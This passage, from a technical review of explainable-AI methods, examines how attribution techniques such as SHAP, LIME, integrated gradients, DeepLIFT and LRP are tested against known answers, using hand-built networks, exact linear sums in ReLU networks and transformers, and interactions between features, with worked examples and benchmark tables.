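For a linear predictor, the right side is the sum of the part's terms. The network need not be accurate, since the measurement describes whatever the network has learned. For example, the time-series classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63.

The researchers tested nine methods, but ran only LIME and the regression version of SHAP on all three types of data. The table shows how much each method's distribution of importance overlaps with the known one, where 1 means complete overlap.

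| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| SHAP (regression version) | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LORE (local rules) | – | – | 0.784 |
| T-SHAP, chosen regions | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.424 | – |

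Miró-Nicolau and colleagues see significant limitations in current techniques, but some of the low scores come from the known answer itself. On images, it gives every pixel of a part the same value, which is the fall in the output when the whole part is removed. In a linear model where a 100-pixel wing and a 10-pixel beak each contribute 1 in total, spread evenly, the exact terms are 0.01 for each wing pixel and 0.1 for each beak pixel, but the known answer is 1 for all 110 pixels. When both sets of values are scaled to sum to 1, they overlap by only 0.59, so a method that returned every term exactly would appear to misplace about 40% of the importance.

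For tables, it is hard to say what "removing" a feature means. The researchers divide the range of each feature into 100 steps and lower the feature by one step, which avoids choosing a baseline and keeps the input realistic. For a linear predictor, the output then falls by $w_j/100$. The loan applicant with features $(4, 2, 2)$ and weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$ would have a known answer of $(0.02, -0.01, 0.005)$, which is proportional to the weights, not to the terms $(8, -2, 1)$. The gradient's score of 0.980 follows almost directly from this choice, just as its perfect score in OpenXAI followed from the use of coefficients. The lower scores for integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP are not evidence that they computed contributions badly.

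### What a failure on a hand-built network proves

Both *AttributionLab* and Lee and colleagues concede that hand-built networks may not represent the networks people use. Their defense begins from the fact that developers usually offer an attribution method for a whole class of networks, $\mathcal{F}$. If $M(f)$ measures how well the method's scores for network $f$ match the known answer, the developers' claim amounts to

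$$M(f) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F},$$

where $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable agreement. A single network below $\gamma$ refutes the claim, and no number of networks above it can prove it. *AttributionLab* accordingly treats its test as a way to reject methods, never to certify them.

The logic is sound, but most users only need a method that works on the networks that training produces, so a failure matters to them only if its cause can occur there too. In the conflict unit, the cause is a single hidden unit that switches off. Training seems to spread the same job over many units, as Lee and colleagues suggest, and the error of integrated gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060. The alpha-beta rule's loss of signs is more worrying because it requires only two hidden units that push the output in opposite directions, and any sizable trained network is likely to have many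 such pairs.

Passing a test on one hand-built network is weak evidence that a method will be accurate even on another one. Input times gradient had no error on the linear unit but an error of 11.899 on the unit with a meaningful zero. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 methods on eight trained image networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers. A good result on the pixel counter, which is convolutional, is therefore weak evidence that a method is accurate on a transformer.

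Hand-built networks are most convincing when they expose faulty software. In the *XAI-Units* network that is linear up to its softmax, some features add the same amount to every class score, so they cannot affect the probabilities and should get an attribution of zero. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the widely used library Captum, gave them a mean squared attribution of 62.9. The method's inventors recommend explaining the class scores before the softmax and then subtracting the average over the classes. Captum did the subtraction only when explaining the probabilities after the softmax.

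When Lee and colleagues explained the class scores without subtracting the average, the error was 0.991. This isn't a mistake, since these features do have nonzero terms in each class score. Subtracting the average removed those terms and brought the error to zero. On trained networks with an average accuracy of 94%, the faulty default had an error of only 0.002, lower than that of integrated gradients. An evaluator who tested only trained networks would probably have missed the fault.

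## Exact linear sums inside a deep network

A trained network is rarely a linear function of its inputs, but it computes many weighted sums internally. An evaluator can compute the terms of those sums from the weights and the values of the units. If these terms could serve as a known answer against which to test attribution methods, evaluators would not need to build a network by hand or assume what a network has learned.

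### The last layer

In most classifiers, the score for class $k$ is a weighted sum of the units $h_i$ in the last hidden layer:

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_i w_{ki} h_i.$$

This is a linear predictor with the hidden units as features and $w_{ki} h_i$ as its terms. An attribution method that scores the hidden units instead of pixels can be checked against these terms.

Draelos and Carin (2020) ran this check on Grad-CAM in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. The last convolutional layer of an image network is a stack of small maps, each recording how strongly one pattern is present at each location. A location's contribution is the sum of its terms, value times weight, over all the maps. Grad-CAM averages each map's weights over the locations before multiplying them by the values. Suppose a map has values of 2 and 1 at two locations, with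 weights of 3 and −1. The terms are 6 and −1. The average weight is 1, so Grad-CAM returns 2 and 1, which makes the second location seem to support the class when it actually counts against it.

On 1,449 photographs with 20 classes of object, Grad-CAM's average distance from the exact terms ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. The distance for HiResCAM, which does not average the gradients as Grad-CAM does, was necessarily zero because its formula is the formula for the exact terms. The two methods give the same map, up to scaling, in the many networks that average each feature map before the last layer.

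The known answer is valid here because the class score is linear in the hidden units. With a baseline of zero for every unit, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values would return the same terms. Grad-CAM was the less accurate method, but its maps overlapped slightly more with the objects, and for most classes crowd workers more often judged them to be focused on the object.

Draelos and Carin conclude that HiResCAM highlights only the locations the model used. Their proof applies only to locations in the final maps. Each cell of a final map depends on a wide area of the photograph, and the terms do not show which pixels in that area mattered. They note that the guarantee fails for networks that end in several fully connected layers.

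### What each layer of a transformer adds

Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain a much longer sum. For each token (a word or part of a word), the network keeps a vector called the residual stream. Vectors are added to it by attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and by multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. After the last layer, the network normalizes the total (divides it by a measure of its size) and uses the result to compute a score for each possible next token.

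*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) writes the difference between the scores of two answers $y$ and $y'$ as

$$\text{score}(y) - \text{score}(y') = \sum_j \frac{u \cdot c_j}{\rho}.$$

Each $c_j$ is one of the vectors that add up to the total, either the token's starting vector or the output of one attention head or MLP. The vector $u$ is the difference between the two answers' output weights, and $\rho$ is the size of the total. The sum is exact. In Qwen, one of the models studied, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change in the logit difference when the researchers flipped the class, and 46 heads accounted for 80%.

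*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes this technique, called direct logit attribution, as a measure of each component's direct effect on the output. This description is only approximately right, because $\rho$ depends on every component. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that holding $\rho$ fixed leaves the output unchanged. However, it changes what we would predict if a component were missing.

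Suppose two components output $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. The network adds them, divides the total by its length, and uses the first number as the score. The total is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so the score is $3/5 = 0.6$. The first component's term is $3/5 = 0.6$ and the second's is $0/5 = 0$. But without the second component the score would be $3/3 = 1$, so that component lowers the score by 0.4 even though its term is 0. A component can also have a nonzero term without changing the score. If a third component adds another $(3, 4)$, the total becomes $(6, 8)$, which has length 10. The third component's term is $3/10 = 0.3$, but the score is 0.6 with or without it.

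In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared each attention head's term in GPT-2 Small with the change in the correct token's score when they subtracted the head's vector from the final total. Across 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average effect. They then replaced the normalization with division by a constant and trained the model a little further, which reduced the error to zero. This gives an evaluator an exact known answer, but for a slightly different network that predicts text a little less well and is overconfident.

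The change also disabled a group of "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 Medium. These neurons raise or lower all the output scores about equally, so their terms in the difference between two scores are close to zero. Direct logit attribution would therefore miss them, even though they affect the original model's predictions by changing the size of the total.

One remedy is to follow the normalized score as the total grows. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) does this for a video classifier that also has a residual stream. It averages the slope of the score along the path from the total before a block of layers to the total after it, which is integrated gradients with the previous total as the baseline. In the example, the second component would get −0.4. The result depends on the order of the components, but the layers of a network have an order, unlike the features of an input.

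Even if normalization were handled perfectly, these terms would not show where the information came from. If an early head copies a name and a late head passes it to the output, the late head gets the direct credit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* makes the same point and traces the earlier steps separately.

### The linear pieces of a ReLU network

ReLU networks offer an exact sum that reaches all the way back to the inputs. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a linear predictor. For one hidden layer with weights $W$ and intercepts $b$, and an output layer with weights $v$ and intercept $c$,

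$$f(x) = v^\top D\,(Wx + b) + c = (v^\top D W)\,x + (v^\top D b + c),$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each unit that is on and 0 for each unit that is off. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, give the formula for any number of layers.

The same sum can be split in more than one way. In the earlier network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2)$, both units are active at $(3, 1)$, and the terms for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 3 and −1. The first unit contributes 3 and 1 to these terms, and the second contributes 0 and −2. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) builds explanations from such subsets of units, which can show evidence for and against a class separately.

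The difficulty is that the formula holds $D$ fixed, although the inputs determine which units are on. Take a single unit,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

at the point $(1, 1)$. The unit is on, and the local sum is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so each feature has a term of 1. But the output at $(0, 0)$ is 0, so moving from zero to $(1, 1)$ raises the output by only 1, while the two terms add up to 2. The local linear model goes wrong at the baseline, where it predicts −1.

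Integrated gradients from zero gives each feature 0.5, because the unit is off for the first half of the path and has a slope of 1 for the second half. Shapley values also give 0.5 each, because in either order, switching on the first feature leaves the output at 0 and switching on the second raises it to 1.

If an evaluator took the local sum as the known answer, both methods would fail. Input times gradient would have no error on this or any other ReLU network, because it is defined as the local sum. The z rule with intercepts in its denominators would also have no error, because it reduces to input times gradient in such networks, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) notes. The benchmark would reward a choice of definition, much as OpenXAI did with coefficients.

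Like all input-times-gradient scores, the terms of the local sum change when we shift the data. If we subtract 1 from both features and adjust the intercept to compensate, the point becomes $(0, 0)$ and both features get a score of 0.

One sound way to use these linear pieces is to choose a baseline in the same piece as the input. With a baseline of $(0.75, 0.75)$, the unit is on at both the baseline and the input. The two features' terms are 0.25 each, and their sum equals the difference between the outputs of 1 and 0.5. Each piece is convex, so the straight path from baseline to input stays inside it, and integrated gradients must return the terms.

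Occlusion and Shapley values need a stricter condition, because they also evaluate points that mix features of the input and the baseline. Suppose the input is $(2, 0)$ and the baseline is $(0, 2)$. The unit is on at both points, and the terms are 2 and −2. But occluding the first feature gives $(0, 0)$, where the unit is off, so the output falls by 1 instead of 2. An evaluator can detect such changes by recording which units are on at every point the method uses.

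Suitable baselines may be hard to find. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units on about 7,900 credit applicants with 35 features. The applicants fell into 7,423 pieces, nearly one for each person. An average applicant, used as a baseline, would seldom share a piece with the applicant whose score is being explained. The test would mostly have to use baselines very close to the input, so it could show little about how a method handles larger differences.

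### What to do with the intercepts

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, keep the intercepts in the explanation. For a ReLU network with intercepts $b_k$, they prove that

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}.$$

The first sum is input times gradient. The second gives a score to every unit that has an intercept, and is zero if no unit has one. In a convolutional network, these units have locations in the image, so Srinivas and Fleuret combine their scores with the input scores into one saliency map called FullGrad. They describe this map as approximate, so the exact sum holds for the full list of scores, not for the map.

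To argue for including the intercepts, they first note that a linear predictor with $D$ features has $D + 1$ parameters, so $D$ scores cannot describe it fully. They then prove that, in general, no saliency map can satisfy both a broad form of completeness and "weak dependence". Completeness in this broad form requires the output to be recoverable from the scores and the input. Weak dependence requires the scores to be the same for every input in a linear piece.

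Weak dependence is a reasonable requirement for weights but not for contributions. The exact terms of a linear predictor violate it, since the loan applicant with terms of $(8, -2, 1)$ and an applicant with a different income should not get the same scores. Srinivas and Fleuret's example against integrated gradients also judges contributions by a requirement suited to weights. It uses a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. From a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the two features 2.5 and 3.5 at $(1.5, 1.5)$, but 10 and 6 at $(4, 4)$. They find the change of order counterintuitive because the slopes are 3 and 1 at both points. But the second feature has the steeper slope at the start of the path, and a method that measures contributions from zero should include that part.

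Scoring intercepts can also give a feature too little credit. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 2$. Its slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so the full-gradient sum gives 1 to an intercept and nothing to the only feature. For curved activation functions, Srinivas and Fleuret treat whatever slope times input does not account for as an "implicit bias". In the first section's example, $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, the feature would get 0.034 and the implicit bias 0.96. Such a sum is exact for any differentiable function, so its exactness is not evidence that the feature's score is right.

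*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) takes the opposite approach with DeepLIFT, which never gives a score to an intercept. One example is the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 9.9$ the output is 0, and input times gradient gives the feature 0. At $x = 10.1$ the output is only 0.1, but input times gradient gives the feature 10.1 and the intercept −10. DeepLIFT compares each unit with its value at a baseline input, here zero, and gives the feature 0.1. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at $(1, 1)$, it gives each feature 0.5.

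### Treating a transformer as linear for one input

A transformer that uses ReLUs is not piecewise linear, because it also multiplies quantities that depend on the input. *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows that its output for any single input is still an exact sum if we hold fixed the attention scores, which set how much a head takes from each token, and the standard deviation used in normalization. The sum has one part for each token and one for the intercepts.

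Yang and colleagues object to leaving the intercept's part as it is, because the inputs affect it by switching units on and off. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the intercept's part is −1 at $(1, 1)$, but if both inputs were 0, the unit would be off and the intercept would contribute 0. They therefore set the intercept's part to 0 and divide the −1 between the features in proportion to their parts, which reduces each feature's part from 1 to 0.5.

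This matches DeepLIFT because, in an ordinary ReLU network, the version that divides by signed parts is equivalent to DeepLIFT's basic rule with a baseline of zero. The correction turns a sum that described one linear piece into a comparison with a baseline.

The method was tested on two sets of film reviews and on English-to-German translation. The table shows how much the predicted probability changed when the highest-scoring tokens were deleted (20% of each review, or four tokens in translation).

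| Method | Short reviews | Long reviews | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 5.69 | 3.33 | 30.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.60 | 30.56 | 68.23 |
| Occlusion | 53.29 | 59.67 | 68.83 |
| Linear sum, intercepts separate | 48.94 | 81.63 | 66.98 |
| Linear sum, intercepts divided | 57.69 | 87.11 | 67.95 |

Dividing the intercepts helped on all three tasks, and the gap to other methods was largest on long reviews, where deleting a single token has little effect. However, these results come from a deletion test, which partly measures how the network responds to damaged text. The researchers also had to replace the review classifier's smooth activation function with ReLU and fine-tune the model, so it differed slightly from the standard classifier.

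To justify holding the attention scores and the standard deviation fixed, Yang and colleagues measured the gradients that pass through them. For short reviews, these gradients had an average size of 0.0006, compared with 10.35 through the rest of the network. In translation, the figures were 2.26 and 15.05. Small gradients are weak support for ignoring attention, because a head that gives nearly all its attention to one word may hardly respond to a small change in the input, even though the prediction depends on which word it attends to.

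Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applies the same idea to Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other language models without altering their weights. Golden freezes part of each activation function as well as attention and normalization. The resulting linear map reproduces the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million. Golden notes that it does so only at the exact input for which it was computed, not at nearby inputs.

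The function $x^2$ shows that such a map can be exact at an input and still have the wrong slope there. At $x = 3$, freezing one of the two factors gives the linear function $3x$, which returns the correct value of 9. But the true slope is 6, and at $x = 4$ the frozen function returns 12 instead of 16. In a ReLU network, the local weights are the true slopes throughout each linear piece. A frozen transformer's weights lack this property, so its terms are a poor known answer for either sensitivities or contributions.

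### Exact sums that disagree on language models

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compared three methods that divide a language model's score in this way. They differ in what they hold fixed and where they stop:

- **LRP**, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, holds the attention scores fixed, so all the relevance goes to the content that the heads bring in.
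- **AttnLRP** divides the relevance equally between the attention scores and that content.
- **ALTI-Logit** also holds the attention scores fixed, but leaves the MLPs' contributions with the MLPs instead of tracing them back to tokens.

For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, holding $x_1$ fixed assigns 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, while dividing the product equally assigns 1/2 to each. Both pairs sum to the output, 1. Ordinary input times gradient assigns 1 to each input, which counts the product twice.

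The task was to choose the singular or plural form of a verb. The researchers used about 28,500 sentences from Wikipedia, each with at least one misleading noun between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They explained the difference between the scores of the two verb forms and treated the subject as the correct attribution. The table shows how often at least one of the two tokens with the highest attribution scores belonged to the subject, for sentences where the model chose the correct verb form.

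| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Input times gradient | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
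| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between models with such similar components. They also proved that LRP and AttnLRP are equivalent to input times gradient with the gradients modified, mainly by having the software treat certain quantities as constants. The difference between 0.365 and 0.884 on the smaller Llama model therefore comes entirely from the rules for handling the model's nonlinear parts.

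The grammatical subject is a known answer based on the data, so the test assumes that the model relies on it. A model may also infer the verb's number from words such as "these" or "several", and a method that correctly reported this would score lower. The assumption is still safer here than for objects in photographs, because the sentences contain misleading nouns, and a model that relied on the nearest noun would often choose the wrong verb. The choice of known answer is therefore unlikely to explain the near-random results for input times gradient on GPT-2. The smaller gaps between the three decomposition methods are less conclusive.

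The researchers also tried a measure based on the assumption that the subject should get positive scores and every other token zero or negative scores. No method did much better on it than random scores, and most did worse. The researchers conclude that this assumption about signs is not reasonable.

Annotation errors can matter as much as the choice of method. In an earlier benchmark, Ferrando and colleagues took the first subject in each sentence as the known answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 Small in that benchmark, on a measure based on the subject's rank. Arras and colleagues used the right subjects and found a score of 0.81.

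## Interactions between features

In a linear predictor, each feature has its own term, and the terms add up to the prediction. In $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2$, however, the product $x_1 x_2$ depends on both features and cannot be written as a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. Such a part is called an interaction. Deep networks contain many interactions. Even a single hidden unit, such as the $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ of the previous section, makes the effect of one feature depend on the other.

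### Functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits a function into single-feature parts and interactions. It goes back to work by Hoeffding in 1948, and Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, use it to compare attribution methods. For two features,

$$f(x) = f_\varnothing + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1, x_2).$$

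The constant $f_\varnothing$ is the average output. To get $f_1$, we hold the first feature at its value, average the output over the second, and subtract the constant. The interaction $f_{12}$ is whatever remains. With more features, the same recipe continues through pairs, triples and larger sets $S$:

$$f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{-S})\big] - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(x),$$

where $X_{-S}$ stands for the features outside $S$. An evaluator who prefers a single baseline can insert its values for those features instead of averaging.

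The size of an interaction depends on the baseline. For a product and a baseline $r$,

$$x_1 x_2 = r_1 r_2 + r_2(x_1 - r_1) + r_1(x_2 - r_2) + (x_1 - r_1)(x_2 - r_2).$$

If the baseline is not zero, the product therefore contains single-feature parts. At the point $(2, 3)$, where the product is 6, they are as follows:

| Baseline | Constant | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
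| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The interaction vanishes in the last row only because the first feature equals its baseline value. No baseline removes it at every point.

When we average over data, the interaction's share of the variance also depends on the features' means. If the two features are independent with means of 3 and variances of 1, the variance of their product is $9 + 9 + 1 = 19$, and the interaction accounts for 1 of the 19. If both means are zero, it accounts for all the variance. Whether features interact also depends on which output we explain. For positive features, $\log(x_1 x_2) = \log x_1 + \log x_2$ has no interaction, and a logistic regression has interactions in its probability but not in its log-odds.

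Correlated features can produce interactions even in a linear function if we average only over cases that match the present features, as conditional Shapley values do. Take $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. Given only $x_1$, the expected value of $x_2$ is $0.8x_1$, and the reverse holds given only $x_2$, so the single-feature parts are $1.8x_1$ and $1.8x_2$. The remainder, $-0.8(x_1 + x_2)$, counts as an interaction. Fumagalli and colleagues give the general formula, which also explains why conditional Shapley values gave a score of $0.4x_2$ to a feature that the model does not use. That feature gets $0.8x_2$ by itself and half of an interaction of $-0.8x_2$.

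In 2007, Hooker proposed a definition for correlated features that avoids this by requiring each interaction to be uncorrelated with the parts that involve fewer of the same features. A linear predictor then keeps its terms and has no interaction. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) builds on Hooker's definition. In one demonstration, it uses a network trained on 60,000 black-and-white images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and combines the components into Shapley values for the probability that the digit is a 3.

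### Four methods and two products

An attribution method returns one score per feature, so it has to handle each interaction in some way. The table shows how four methods handle the interaction at $(2, 3)$ with a zero baseline.

| Method | $x_1 x_2$ (value 6) | $x_1^2 x_2$ (value 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 6, 6 | 24, 12 |
| Occlusion | 6, 6 | 12, 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 3 | 8, 4 |
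| Shapley values | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |

Occlusion gives the whole interaction to each feature, because setting either one to zero makes the product zero. Input times gradient overcounts by a factor that grows with the powers in the product, so its scores are twice those of integrated gradients for $x_1 x_2$ and three times for $x_1^2 x_2$.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, derive general rules from a Taylor expansion, which expresses the output as a sum of powers and products of the features' distances from the baseline. ReLU networks have no such expansion, so the theory uses a smooth approximation. Integrated gradients divides each product among its features in proportion to their powers, here 2 to 1, while Shapley values divide it equally.

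Deng and colleagues propose three requirements for a fair division. A part that involves only one feature should go entirely to that feature, an interaction should go only to the features involved in it, and the amounts allocated should add up to the interaction. Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet all three. Occlusion violates the last requirement. Input times gradient also violates it on these products, although Deng and colleagues describe the method as allocating a single-feature effect and no interactions. Their description treats the network as a linear function with the slopes it has at the input, but those slopes already contain the interaction. For $x_1 x_2$, the slopes are 3 and 2 at the input $(2, 3)$ but zero at the baseline.

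The proportional and equal rules agree whenever no feature in a product is raised to a power above one. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) likewise notes that integrated gradients equals the Shapley value under certain conditions on the function. It adds that Shapley values depend only on the outputs at the corners, where each feature is at either its baseline or its actual value. Integrated gradients depends on the slopes along the path from the baseline to the actual input.

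### Why a linear test cannot choose between them

The attributions (8, 4) and (6, 6) for $x_1^2 x_2$ both satisfy completeness. Linear tests cannot show which is right, because a linear predictor has no products to divide between features. A curved additive function, such as the target of the ocean benchmark, cannot show this either, because each of its terms depends on only one feature.

Both answers are defensible. Removing either feature eliminates the whole 12, which favors dividing it equally. But equal division depends on how the dataset's designer split the data into features. Suppose the value 2 is stored in two identical columns, and the model multiplies the two columns and $x_2$ together. Each of the three columns then has a Shapley value of 4, so the quantity that used to get 6 now gets 8. Integrated gradients gives it 8 in both cases.

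Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, generalize this point. If we divide each feature's move from baseline to actual value into many small steps and treat each step as a separate player, the Shapley values of a smooth function approach integrated gradients. They also give two examples where the methods disagree, both at $(5, 1)$ with a zero baseline. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3 = 216$, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. For $\min(x_1, x_2) = 1$, integrated gradients gives 0 and 1, because only the smaller feature limits the output. Their published Shapley values for this case, 2.5 and −1.5, would be right if an absent feature were left out of the minimum. Their definition instead sets it to zero, which gives 0.5 and 0.5, still different from integrated gradients.

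Each method is the only one that meets a particular list of axioms. The lists share four, including linearity and a zero score for unused features, and differ in the fifth:

- **Proportionality**, for integrated gradients: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values. The 180 and 36 above are in the ratio 5 to 1, as the features are.
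- **Demand monotonicity**, for Shapley values: if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its score.

Each method violates the axiom that the other satisfies. The Shapley values of 170 and 46 are not in the ratio 5 to 1. With $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from 0.5 to 5 raises the minimum from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the integrated-gradients score of $x_1$ from 0.5 to 0. Sundararajan and Najmi do not say which method is better for the minimum, but they find integrated gradients somewhat more principled for the cube. They also note that for images with a black baseline, integrated gradients evaluates dimmed copies of the picture, while Shapley values require pictures in which some pixels are black and others unchanged.

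*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes many methods by their policy for distributing interactions and concludes that researchers need to identify their goals before choosing a method. That seems right for this dispute, because evaluators can check whether software follows its stated policy but have no known correct answer against which to check the policy itself.

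### The variance of an interaction

Interactions also account for part of the variance of the predictions. Let $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2$, with independent standard normal features. The three terms are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the output has variance 3, of which 1 comes from the interaction. As before, we compute a feature's share from the covariance of its scores with the output.

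| Method, from a zero baseline | Score of feature 1 | Shares | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient; occlusion | $x_1 + x_1 x_2$ | 2, 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients; Shapley values | $x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} x_1 x_2$ | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 |

The scores sum to 4, which exceeds the variance of the output by 1 because the pair's contribution of 1 is counted twice. An evaluator can check the sum without knowing the function, so the check also works on a trained network. If the sum differs from the variance, the scores do not divide the prediction among the features, though they may still measure something else. Engineers call the score of 2 a total Sobol index, and it measures how much variance would remain, on average, if we knew every feature except this one.

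The function $x_1^2 x_2$ also has a variance of 3 when the features are independent standard normals, and three complete methods divide it in three ways:

| Method | Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley values from zero | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley values averaged over the data | 1 | 2 |

The last row differs from the one above it because $x_1^2$ averages 1 across the data, not 0. The second feature therefore has a part of its own, $x_2$, with a variance of 1, and the remaining variance of 2 belongs to the pair. The baseline can therefore be ignored in the covariance test only when features do not interact.

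*InstaSHAP* (2025) uses the same division of variance to describe what an additive model misses when the inputs are independent. The best additive approximation to $x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2$ is $x_1 + x_2$, which explains two thirds of the variance. An evaluator could therefore fit an additive model to a network's outputs to estimate roughly how much of the network's behavior an additive test can represent. The estimate is less reliable when inputs are correlated, because single-feature functions can then reproduce part of an interaction.

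### Testing methods on models with some interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer ran the largest test of this kind, on models that are mostly additive but contain some interactions. If a model contains the term $x_1 x_2$, the pair has one known contribution, while LIME or SHAP returns a score for each feature. To compare them, the researchers wrote an algorithm called MatchEffects, which links each term to every score that shares a feature with it and groups everything that is connected, directly or indirectly. It then compares the sum of the scores in each group with the sum of the true contributions. For example, at $(2, 3)$ the product contributes 6, so scores of 3 and 3 pass.

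They generated 2,000 formulas, each with 2 to 1,024 features, and up to 95% of a formula's features had no effect. The formulas combined powers, logarithms, exponentials, products, ratios, minimums and similar operations, with interactions of two or three features. The feature values were independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The five methods were LIME, SHAP, MAPLE, SHAPR (a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations) and partial dependence, which averages the prediction over the data while holding one feature at its value.

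Every method's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP had the lowest errors. LIME appeared to improve on models with many features only because it failed to produce explanations for the more complicated ones. SHAP explained 91% of the models and SHAPR 40%.

The researchers then trained models on four real datasets. Some were generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and others were sums of small neural networks, each with its own features. For images of handwritten digits shrunk to 12 by 10 pixels, they used a convolutional network whose filters each covered two pixels. The table shows the average cosine distance from the known answer.

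| Data | Model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| | Network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Reoffending | GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| | Network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| Home equity loans | GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| | Network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
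| Digits | Network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

Some of these errors could mislead a user badly. One feature of the Boston data is a transformed version of the proportion of Black residents in a town. SHAP recovered its effect on the network's predicted prices with a typical error of 0.13 times the interquartile range of the true contributions. The error was 1.7 times that range for SHAPR, 3.0 times for LIME and 3.6 times for MAPLE, which missed the effect entirely.

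The high errors of partial dependence are harder to interpret. On an additive model, its value for a feature differs from the true contribution only by a constant, the average of all the other parts. Carmichael and Scheirer convert the scores of the other methods to a common definition of contribution but do not describe doing so for partial dependence. They observe that some of the recovered curves have the right shape but the wrong height, as a missing constant would produce.

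They also checked whether methods whose scores add up to accurate predictions have more accurate individual scores. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across the seven models. With at most five methods per model, these correlations are very uncertain, but they give no reason to treat accurate sums as evidence of accurate scores.

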